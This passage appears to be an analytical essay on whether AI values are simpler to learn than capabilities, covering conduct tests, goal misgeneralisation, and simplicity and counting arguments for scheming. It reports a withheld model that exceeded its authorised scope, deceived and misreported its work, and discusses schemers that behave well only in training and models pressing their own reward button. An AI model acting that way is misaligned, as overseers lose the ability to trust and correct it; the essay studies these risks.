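Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that the strongest models are probably already better at moral reasoning than the median human. That could be true even if every *MoReBench* score is accurate, because the median person would probably score badly against a philosopher's list of 20 criteria.

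### Tests of conduct

All of these moral tests except MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model judges or reasons, not what it does when it has a job to finish. In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October because of safety concerns its researchers raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

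CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said a new model the company held back "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope or on how it told users about the work it had done. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was better than OpenAI's earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help. But it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and showed more deception.

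The date on which machines first pass a test is less informative for conduct than for mathematics. T(B, s) records the first system to reach the target, which is usually enough for mathematics because later models seldom lose the ability. Conduct can get worse from one model to the next, so a company that passes a conduct test one year may fail it the next.

A conduct test can also be too easy to pass, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle will never exceed its authority. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", and GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. A model's score for staying within scope therefore means little without a score for how much of the work it finished.

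Pope argues that a system becomes aligned before it becomes dangerous. This is a claim about order, so benchmark saturation should be the measure that suits it best. Tests of everyday moral judgement did saturate early. But by September 2026 OpenAI was reporting a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and weeks later it was holding back the next model because that model had exceeded its authority. It is hard to see good conduct coming before dangerous ability in that sequence. The evidence is thin, because OpenAI set the bar itself and hasn't published the tests. A company can also set a much stricter standard for conduct than for skill, which would make models pass the conduct tests later even if good conduct were no harder to learn.

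## Simple compared with what: rival goals that fit the same training

A network can learn both mathematics and morality, but it ends up with only one of the goals that would produce the same behaviour on the training data. Critics of the simplicity argument therefore think that human values should be compared with these rival goals, and that comparing them with skills is irrelevant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an advanced skill takes 100,000 bits to describe, the values the developers intend take 1,000, and a rival goal that fits the training equally well takes 980. The intended values are a hundred times simpler than the skill, but a learner that favours short descriptions would still end up with the rival goal.

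Rivals are less of a problem for skills because a wrong belief, like the logarithm error in the bridge model, usually leads to a bad result that exposes it. A wrong goal may produce no bad results in training. As long as good service earns good tips, a courier who cares only about tips is as punctual as one who cares about his customers, so his employer sees nothing to correct. The difference appears only when the two goals lead to different actions, for instance when he can earn a tip by hiding that he broke the parcel.

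*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same set of optimal policies on every distribution of cases used in training. Training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the unintended goal on new cases, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The result shows that this can happen but does not establish how often it will.

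The standard example comes from a video game. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could still play the game well, but going to that spot had earned the same reward as collecting the coin throughout training. Moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem.

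### How much evidence it takes

Suppose that each extra bit in a goal's description halves the chance that training settles on it. If the intended goal is g bits longer than its rival, it starts at odds of 2^(−g). Each training example then multiplies the odds by r, which is how many times better the intended goal accounts for that example than the rival does:

odds after n examples = 2^(−g) × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

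With a gap of 20 bits, the odds for the intended goal start at about one to a million. Twenty examples that each favour it two to one bring the odds to even, and ten more bring them to about 1,000 to one. But if both goals lead to the same behaviour on an example, r is 1 and the odds don't change.

| Gap | What the examples do | Examples needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | Each favours the intended goal two to one | 20 |
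| 1,000 bits | Each favours the intended goal two to one | 1,000 |
| 1,000 bits | One in 10,000 favours it two to one, and the rest fit both goals | 10 million |
| Any | All fit both goals | No number is enough |

Sam Marks's comment on *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* describes two goals that could fit the same training equally well. A model has learned in pre-training that its overseers have a thumbs-up button that determines its reward. So far in fine-tuning, the overseers have pressed the button exactly when they were happy. "People are happy" and "the thumbs-up button is pressed" therefore both fit every example, and Marks thinks they may be about equally simple to a model with a rich enough picture of the world. If so, g is about zero, and since every r is 1, the odds stay near even however long training lasts.

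Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, is much more worried about rival goals than Pope or Belrose, but less worried about this one. In a talk published as *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he says a model is unlikely to care literally about its reward signal, because the signal is complicated to specify in terms of the model's surroundings. He expects a goal about humans to be simpler, which would give "people are happy" an advantage. Nobody knows how large that advantage is, and it would shrink for a model that has read a lot about how companies train chatbots. Marks himself points out that a model can form a goal about the button only once it knows the button exists, so the problem could appear suddenly as models improve.

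A head start also doesn't last if the overseers make mistakes. Suppose they press the button for a flattering but false answer in 2 per cent of cases, and each such case favours the rival two to one. A thousand examples would contain 20 of these, enough to cancel a 20-bit advantage for the intended goal. Another thousand would put the rival ahead by a million to one. Marks also argues that if the reward favours looking good over being good, a helpful starting bias won't be enough, unless developers stop training early and the model is already reliably aligned by then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

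### Whether a gap of 1,000 bits is small

One participant in the online debate argued that the aligned solution and the deceptive one differ by at most 1,000 bits, so very little data is needed to tell them apart. If each example favours the aligned solution by two to one, a difference of that size would be offset by 1,000 examples, the number in the LIMA fine-tuning set.

This assumes that the two goals recommend different behaviour on the training examples, and that the behaviour recommended by the intended goal then earns more reward. Drawing requirements from a wide population, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose, makes such differences more likely. The claim also assumes that there are few rivals. If 2^20 rivals, about a million, are each as long as the intended goal, the odds against the intended goal are about a million to one, the same as with a single rival 20 bits shorter.

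The first assumption fails in the case the participant was discussing. In deceptive alignment, or scheming, a system behaves well in training because it has worked out that doing so will let it keep its own goal and pursue it later. It does what the developers want on every example it recognises as training, so r is 1 on all of them, and a gap of 1,000 bits is as hard to close as a gap of a billion.

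The participant's fallback argument is that if values are simple, a model will learn them before it learns to deceive. Pope's case also depends on this order of learning, which Hubinger disputes. He points out that early in training, a rough version of a goal earns nearly as much reward as a perfect one, so there is little pressure to perfect it. Most of the early gains come from understanding the world better, which eventually includes understanding training itself. For a language model, pre-training supplies value concepts and a good deal of text about machine learning at the same time. Nobody knows whether fine-tuning makes the model act on the value concepts before it can use what it learned about machine learning to deceive.

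### The simplicity argument for scheming

Hubinger's case for expecting schemers compares three kinds of system, all of which know what the developers want and behave perfectly in training. An internally aligned system has the intended goal written into it. A corrigibly aligned one has a pointer, an instruction to find out what the developers want and do that. A deceptively aligned one has some unrelated long-term goal. He treats each as the sum of three parts:

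complexity = world model + method of planning + goal

All three systems need the same world model and much the same method of planning, so they differ mainly in their goals. The internally aligned system has to store everything the developers want. A pointer to what they want is shorter but easy to get slightly wrong, like a duckling's rule that the first thing it sees is its mother. The deceptive system can have the shortest possible long-term goal. As the developers' wishes get more complicated, the first two goals take longer to describe, but the deceptive system's goal stays the same length.

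Speed counts against schemers, because a system that wants gold coins in the distant future has to work out repeatedly that behaving well now will get them. Carlsmith makes the same objection and adds that this extra reasoning might take extra parameters as well as time.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith examines these arguments and doubts that anyone has been clear about which kind of simplicity training favours. Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code that would reproduce what the network does, a length that depends on the programming language. Carlsmith, in the section "Simplicity arguments for scheming", prefers to count the parameters a network uses. The reason he finds most convincing for training to favour this kind of simplicity is that parameters saved on one job can be used for another and so raise the reward.

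The schemer's advantage looks tiny when counted this way. To pass its training, a schemer also has to understand honesty and helpfulness, so it saves nothing on the concepts. It could save only on whatever turns a concept into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take longer to learn, but someone who has learned both concepts doesn't obviously need more of their brain to pursue it. If a model has 2^50 concepts, a 50-bit address can pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion.

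But 50 bits is tiny only as a share of the model's capacity. Under the rule that each bit halves the chances, 50 bits put the intended goal at odds of about one to 10^15. So the argument depends on how strongly training favours short descriptions, which nobody has measured for goals. A theoretical result called the Levin bound comes closest to the halving rule. It says that randomly chosen parameters will implement a function f with probability at most

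2^(−K(f) + c)

where c is a constant that does not depend on f. This is only an upper limit, and Carlsmith suspects that it may be close to empty, since a function that many parameter settings implement is automatically short to describe in terms of those settings. He gives more weight to experiments in which randomly initialised networks tended to compute functions that were simple by a practical measure. Those experiments concerned small functions of yes-or-no inputs, a long way from goals.

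Carlsmith also argues that if training strongly favoured simplicity, and "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training would produce hydrogen-maximisers even if it had been entirely about gold coins. He is sceptical of this. Goals that come up in training might be simpler for the model to adopt, but that would favour the intended goal, which comes up more than almost any other. Overall, he thinks that schemers probably do have simpler goals, but that the difference may be very small.

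### Counting arguments and the reply to them

A related argument relies on the number of possible goals rather than their simplicity. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, and no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Applied to scheming, the argument is that almost any long-term goal could motivate it, while few goals would make a system behave well for the right reasons, so training should usually produce schemers.

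In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (February 2024), Belrose and Pope parody the counting argument by applying it to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. Nearly all the functions that get the 992 examples right get most of the rest wrong, so a counting argument implies that the network would fail on new sums, but it didn't. They conclude that we can't treat every possible outcome of training as equally likely, and they put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

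The parody works against a bare count, but not against a count that gives longer descriptions less weight. An arbitrary table of answers takes about 1.4 billion bits to describe, while a rule for addition might take 500. Each example rules out all but one in 19,999 of the tables, so after 992 examples only about one table in 2^14,000 is left. The rule starts with a weight of about 2^(−500) and fits every example, so it far outweighs all the surviving tables combined. A weighted count therefore predicts that the network will learn to add.

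In a second parody, Belrose and Pope argue that a preference for simplicity should favour a network that overfits, because it could do something very simple outside its training set, such as always answering zero. But such a network would have to store which 992 problems to answer properly, and specifying a random 992 out of 100 million takes about 18,000 bits, far more than addition takes. A schemer needs no such list, because its good behaviour in training follows from its goal and its understanding of the situation. The comparison with overfitting therefore fails, but only for systems capable of that reasoning. The agent in the coin game could not have schemed, and one defender of counting arguments grants that they provide negligible evidence of doom if scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

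The essay's better arguments do not depend on the parody. Hubinger's sum assumes that a network has a separate slot for a goal, which Belrose and Pope deny. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many surgical plans and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They argue that searching through more plans would turn up oddities that fool the classifier, such as a plan to clean the operating theatre for ever and never operate, but would not make the system blackmail anyone to avoid lawsuits. They also argue that scheming requires long chains of reasoning, which are hard for networks that behave like collections of shallower ones. They add that it requires a sudden change of behaviour in response to subtle cues, whereas networks tend to learn functions that change gradually.

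These claims are rightly about what training favours, but the essay covers them in only a few lines and doesn't quantify them. Carlsmith replied that a schemer pursues the same goal during and after training, so it is not obvious that its rule changes. Hidden reasoning also takes fewer steps inside the network if the model can write some of it down, as reasoning models now do.

### Which goals models adopt

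In experiments so far, when both an intended and an unintended goal fitted the training, models have often learned the unintended one. Hubinger describes networks trained on two classes of object that differed in both colour and shape. When the colours were swapped, the networks always sorted by colour. Training a chat model on bad medical advice tends to make it behave badly in general, although a model that gave bad advice only about medicine would also fit the training. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that researchers have found similar effects after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and on cheating to get rewards.

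Developers can sometimes change which goal a model learns without changing the behaviour in the training examples. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that prompting a model to show a trait during training can suppress that trait at test time. This may be because the prompt already accounts for the behaviour in the examples, so they put less pressure on the model to acquire it as a lasting trait.

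Chance can matter too. Hubinger cites a study that fine-tuned the language model BERT repeatedly on the same data. Some of the resulting models performed equally well on a related task, and others performed very differently. The odds formula assumes that only the examples and the length of the goals matter, so it cannot explain a difference between two runs with identical data.

*The behavioral selection model*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, starts from the principle that we should expect AIs to have motives that make them behave in ways that get those motives selected. An honest wish to help, a wish for reward and a schemer's plan can all fit this principle. The sequel, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that systems that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different outcomes once they are in use.

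So watching more of the same behaviour won't settle which motive a model has. *From personas to intentions* recommends examining the model's internals and setting up situations in which competing motives would lead to different behaviour. In Marks's example, a researcher could give the model a way to press the thumbs-up button itself while the user is plainly unhappy. A model motivated only by the button would press it, unless it recognised the test and expected to be retrained for pressing. In that case, only its internals could reveal its motive.

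## Whether values and skills can be put on one scale

Two rival goals are easy to compare because both pass the same training and differ only in their length in bits. Values and skills have no shared test like this, so to compare them a researcher has to use the same kind of target for both (judging or producing), start from the same model, count the same resource, and set target scores that mean the same thing.

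An experimenter can choose which values and skills to compare, which model to use and which resource to measure. It is harder to decide what score in ethics is equivalent to a given score in mathematics, because the two have no common unit of success.

### Why equal scores need not be equally demanding

A score of 90 per cent on moral verdicts is not necessarily equivalent to 90 per cent on mathematics problems, because each figure depends on which questions the designers chose and how they mark the answers. Adding a hundred easy sums would raise the mathematics score without improving the model. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each turn of a set of conversations, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. On those turns, a language model acting as judge matched the people 93 per cent of the time with yes-or-no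 ratings, but only 63 per cent with a graded scale.

Human disagreement also limits how high a moral score can go. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 questions from the ETHICS test and had three people judge each one. On average, two judges agreed 88.1 per cent of the time. If the verdicts are yes or no and the judges are independent, a fourth person would match the majority of the other three between 88 and 93 per cent of the time. The figure is near 93 if the disagreement is spread evenly over the questions, and near 88 if it comes from about a quarter of them, on which people are evenly split. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority on 88.3 to 88.9 per cent of questions, so they may already have reached the ceiling.

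Experts disagree about mathematics too, when the proofs are in ordinary prose. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into solutions of six olympiad problems and had two experts give each of the 48 results a mark out of 7. The experts gave the same mark 58 per cent of the time. For contests that mark only pass or fail, the paper cites agreement of about 90 per cent, close to the figure for moral verdicts.

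Mathematicians can settle disagreements about a proof by checking the disputed step again or rewriting the proof in a formal language. *FormalProofBench* (2026) points out that a program either accepts a formal proof or doesn't. Two people who disagree about a white lie may still disagree after checking everything. Careless or hurried graders therefore set the ceiling on a test of proofs, while part of the ceiling on a moral test may come from the moral questions themselves.

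A researcher can correct for the floor and ceiling of each test:

adjusted score = (score − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

Suppose a judge scores 80 per cent on a yes-or-no moral test with a ceiling of 90, and 80 per cent on a test of formal proofs with a ceiling of 100. Chance is 50 per cent on both. Measured as a share of the distance from chance to the ceiling, the scores are 0.75 and 0.6, so the same raw score is a better result in ethics. This adjustment aligns the ends of the two scales but not the spacing between them. The last quarter of a moral test may consist of fine points of etiquette, while the last quarter of a proof test may consist of errors that only specialists notice. The scores alone are not enough to determine whether closing one gap is as big an achievement as closing the other.

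Values also have to be compared with a particular task, because general capability includes everything from long division to research mathematics, and moral judgement will look complex next to long division but simple next to research mathematics. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number per model, but it has no category for values. It covers coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI ability.

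Someone could add a moral test to a scale that gives each model an ability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, chosen so that together they predict the scores as well as possible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) developed this approach and uses it to compare the difficulty of different benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) notes that a similar scale has an arbitrary origin and unit, so it could rank two tests but could not show that one is twice as hard. The bigger problem is that a single ability number has to explain every score. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models did worse at resisting sycophancy, and a test like that has no sensible place on the scale. Difficulty here also means how able a model must be to pass, which is closer to benchmark saturation than to the resources needed for learning.

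### Four candidate scales

The most natural common unit is the number of bits of program needed to reach a target score, starting from the same pre-trained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues have shown that researchers can estimate this for real tasks. Their estimates treat Python's libraries as part of the machine, so a proof-checker supplied as a library would add only the line of code that calls it, but no library supplies moral verdicts. The comparison therefore depends on which tools are left out of the count, and it also requires matched target scores. In theory, the choice of tools adds only the constant that comes with any choice of programming language, but that constant could easily exceed the gap the researcher wants to measure.

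Another option is to count the examples a learner needs to match a chosen human percentile. This replaces an arbitrary score with a human one, but the researcher must then choose which humans to use. Suppose the median adult matches the majority's moral verdict 90 per cent of the time and spots errors in olympiad proofs barely better than chance. A learner would then match the median adult on proofs after very few examples. Using mathematicians instead makes the proof target demanding, but it is unclear who their equivalents in ethics are. Moral philosophers are the obvious candidates, but someone who matches the majority verdict more often than other people may only have more typical opinions.

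Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, show why a target has to be set before counting examples. In their example, a form of the parity problem, one learner sees a copy of each answer that is wrong, say, 10 per cent of the time, and the other sees only the raw string of, say, 100 bits. The first learner is right 90 per cent of the time from the start and never improves. The second does no better than a coin toss until it has seen about 100 strings, and is then always right. The first is therefore more accurate after 20 examples but less accurate after 200. Whitney and colleagues remove this dependence on the size of the dataset by fixing the acceptable loss in advance and counting the examples needed to reach it. The ranking still depends on the target, because the first learner reaches 85 per cent accuracy with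 fewer examples, but only the second ever reaches 95 per cent.

A researcher could instead set the error targets so that the expected loss per verdict is the same for both tasks. Suppose a wrongly accepted homework proof wastes £10 of a teacher's time, and a wrongly approved plan does £100,000 of damage on average. If the expected loss is limited to 10 pence per verdict, the proof judge can be wrong one time in 100 and the plan judge one time in a million. By the PAC formula, the plan judge then needs 10,000 times as many examples to learn a rule of the same length.

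This scale captures what Yudkowsky and Soares worry about, but the seriousness of an error depends on how a judgement is used, not on whether it concerns values or skills. If the proof certifies the software that flies an aircraft, the proof judge needs the stricter target. The seriousness of each kind of error also has to be set separately, like the limits that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua set for each requirement. Deciding how serious it is to wrong someone is itself a moral judgement, so the scale depends on some of what it is supposed to measure.

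The remaining candidate for a common scale is how much each kind of knowledge reduces a model's loss when it predicts text. Both moral and mathematical knowledge help with prediction, and the reduction can be measured in bits for both, without a test or an answer key. But this measure mostly depends on how often people write about something. Suppose a general sense of praise and blame saves half a bit on one word in 1,000, and a rule about what a doctor owes an unconscious patient saves five bits on one word in 100 million. Over 10 trillion words, the general sense saves 5 billion bits and the rule saves 500,000. Donoway and colleagues show that their measure of what fine-tuning adds has the same property, because whatever a model learns about rare inputs contributes proportionally little to it. A model could therefore lack the doctor's rule entirely and score almost the same on this scale.

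### One matched pair on five measures

Judging whether a plan wrongs someone can fairly be compared with judging whether a proof is valid, because both are yes-or-no judgments about a piece of writing. In the table, "measured" means an experiment bears on the entry, "argued" means only reasoning supports it, and "unknown" means neither applies.

| Measure | Does the plan wrong someone? | Is the proof valid? | Simpler to judge |
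|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | From scratch, argued: long, because values are many separate facts. Given a pre-trained model: unknown | Formal proof, argued: short, because a few fixed rules settle every step. Prose proof given a pre-trained model: unknown | From scratch, the formal proof. Given a model, unknown |
| Sample complexity | Argued: few new examples for everyday plans, and many requirements to cover for unusual ones | Formal, argued: no examples, because the rules are given. Prose: unknown | The formal proof. Against prose, unknown |
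| Compute | Argued: mostly the cost of foreseeing what the plan would do | Formal, argued: grows with the length of the proof. Prose: unknown | The formal proof, for plans with complicated effects |
| Representational dimension | Measured only for related tasks, such as detecting that a text is about morality | Measured only for a related task, detecting that a final answer is correct | Unknown |
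| Benchmark saturation | Everyday cases, measured: models match the majority about as often as another person would. Unusual plans: unknown | Formal: programs have done it for decades. Prose, measured: models agreed with experts less than experts agreed with each other | The formal proof first, then everyday plans, then prose proofs |

The ranking changes most when the proof is written in prose instead of formal language. A formal proof is simpler to judge than a plan on every measure with an answer, but a plan is simpler to judge than a prose proof on the one measure where experiments allow a comparison. Ospanov and colleagues scored agreement on prose proofs on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The two experts reached 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 even when given a correct solution and a marking scheme, and the best model reached only 0.53 without either. These models date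 from about spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may have closed the gap.

The ranking may change again for unusual plans, since the moral figure comes from short everyday questions. Even on those questions, people and models can reach the same verdict for different reasons. One question in Machidon and colleagues' set is about a driver who says he need not pay cash at a toll booth because he stole the car. Every person and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant, while all the models called it morally wrong. A judge that rejects excuses because they mention something bad will also reject good excuses that sound bad.

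The row on representational dimension has many experiments but no ranking. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six linear probes on small pre-trained models, one for each of six moral themes such as care, fairness and loyalty. The six directions spanned five dimensions, the most that his method could find. But each probe separates sentences about its theme from neutral ones, so it detects the topic rather than whether something is right or wrong. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) tried to read a ten-number profile of how people categorise moral cases, and the best linear probe explained only about a quarter of the variation. In mathematics, *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that simple probes, many of them linear, could often detect whether a model's answer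 was correct, though a correct answer can still follow from an invalid proof.

Two other results make these counts harder to trust. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes probes that separated three kinds of reasoning perfectly, but only by picking up differences in how the tasks were laid out. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports that in 14 models, adding a single "stance" direction to the activations shifted the model's judgement on descriptive statements as well as moral ones. A single direction found for moral judgement may therefore be a direction for judgement in general.

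### When the measures disagree

One task is clearly simpler to learn than another if it is no harder on any measure and easier on at least one. This rule gives only a partial ordering, because if each task is easier on some measure, neither is simpler overall.

A formula that adds up bits, examples and operations would rank the tasks, but it needs exchange rates between the three. Suppose a value task takes 1,000 bits and 50,000 examples, and a skill takes 10,000 bits and 5,000 examples. If one example counts as 0.2 bits, both come to 11,000. If it counts for less, the value task is simpler, and if it counts for more, the skill is. Facts about learning don't determine that rate. A company that pays experts to write examples would set it higher than one with a large archive of examples.

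The same difficulty arises with scores within a single measure. If the curves of length against score for values and skills cross, which of them ranks as simpler depends on which scores the researcher treats as equivalent.

One side could still be simpler to learn on every measure. On any one measure, the way scores are matched would not matter if one side needed less to reach its strictest target than the other needed to reach its loosest useful one. If 3,000 bits were enough to bring moral verdicts up to their ceiling, and even a barely useful judge of proofs took 10,000, the value task would need fewer bits under any pairing of targets. The measures are also linked, since a task that needs fewer bits is more likely to need fewer examples, though not necessarily less compute.

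### Whether any comparison is meaningful

A sceptic can conclude that the question is meaningless, because values and capabilities are both mixed collections, their scores have no common unit, and each way of matching them can give a different answer. Whitney and colleagues make a related complaint that the usual ways of ranking representations always produce an order, even when no candidate can yet do the task.

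The sceptic is right about the general claim but not about every comparison. Nobody can say whether driving is simpler than running, but we can sensibly say that passing a driving test takes fewer hours of practice than finishing a marathon. Although the two activities have no common unit of success, the second comparison has a definite answer because it specifies a resource and a pass mark for each activity, and people chose each pass mark for reasons unrelated to the comparison.

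A researcher can measure how many bits a given pre-trained model needs to match people's verdicts on plans as well as another person does, and compare that with how many it needs to grade proofs as well as an expert does. The result applies to that model and those two standards. It is relevant to safety if the standards are the ones that matter for it, such as judging plans reliably enough to stop a dangerous one and being capable enough to carry one out.

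### An experiment that would test the claim

The experiment needs judging and producing versions of both tasks. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) already tests both writing and checking proofs, with problems from undergraduate courses up to doctoral qualifying exams. For judging, the items could come in pairs that differ in one detail. A plan for sharing out overtime might appear twice, but in one version the manager has already promised the shift to somebody else. Similarly, a proof might appear once intact and once with an unjustified step. A judge that relies on style or topic would then do no better than chance on either task. The mathematical pairs could be built using Ospanov and colleagues' method of inserting errors into correct solutions. Their 48 items would be too few, since a score of 85 per cent would be uncertain by about 10 points either way. Reliably distinguishing 85 from 90 per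 cent takes roughly 700 items per task.

There should be several models of different sizes, all pre-trained but not yet turned into assistants. At least one should have learned from text with most discussion of right and wrong filtered out. If values are easy to learn only because models read so much about them, this model should need many more bits than the others for plans, but about as many for proofs.

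For each task and model, the researchers would plot the shortest program they can find at every score, trying stored examples, adapters and prompts with the same effort on both sides. A lopsided search would favour whichever task got more attention. They could plot examples and trained parameters in the same way. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) offers a template for the parameters. Its method trains a random fraction p of a model's parameters and divides the resulting score by the score after training all of them:

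R = score with a fraction p trainable / score with everything trainable

If a judge reaches 60 per cent with one parameter in 10,000 and 80 per cent with all of them, R is 60/80, or 0.75. The method was designed to find hidden behaviours, so it includes the same test on control models and control behaviours. Here the controls would be random verdicts.

Several people should judge every item so that the researchers can adjust the scores for disagreement. The researchers should also leave some kinds of flaw out of training entirely. A judge of plans might be trained on ones that break promises or cause injury, then tested on ones that exploit someone's confusion. The proof judge might be trained on proofs with missing cases, then tested on proofs that misuse theorems. This tests whether each judge can apply requirements it wasn't trained on, as well as assess new examples.

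Finally, each judge should choose from many candidates, because a search will find candidates that the judge wrongly rates highly. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) did this for proofs in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. When their automatic grader picked the best of 16 attempts, the chosen proofs averaged 4.14 out of 7. Those chosen by a simple pass-or-fail grader averaged 2.48, and those chosen by human graders averaged 4.62. The automatic grader closed 78 per cent of the gap between the simple grader and the human graders, and the same calculation would work for plans.

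The optimists' case would be strengthened most if judging plans took fewer bits and examples than judging prose proofs in every model, regardless of how the scores were matched, and if this held for unseen kinds of wrong and under search. It would also help them if producing a plan that works and wrongs nobody took only slightly more bits than producing one that works. The difference would roughly measure how many bits the values alone add at the same level of skill.

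The pessimists' case would be stronger if the curve for plans rose steeply near its ceiling while the curve for proofs stayed flat, or if judges of plans failed on kinds of wrongdoing they had not seen while judges of proofs handled unseen kinds of error. Another strong piece of evidence would be a search that found plans that fooled the judge at a program length where it found no such proofs. If the curves crossed, each side would be right about a different standard, and the crossing point would mark the change from one standard to the other.

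Even if the optimists were entirely right, that would show only that a system can judge by human values and produce fitting output on request. We would need a separate test, comparing the intended goal with rival goals, to learn whether the system adopts those values.
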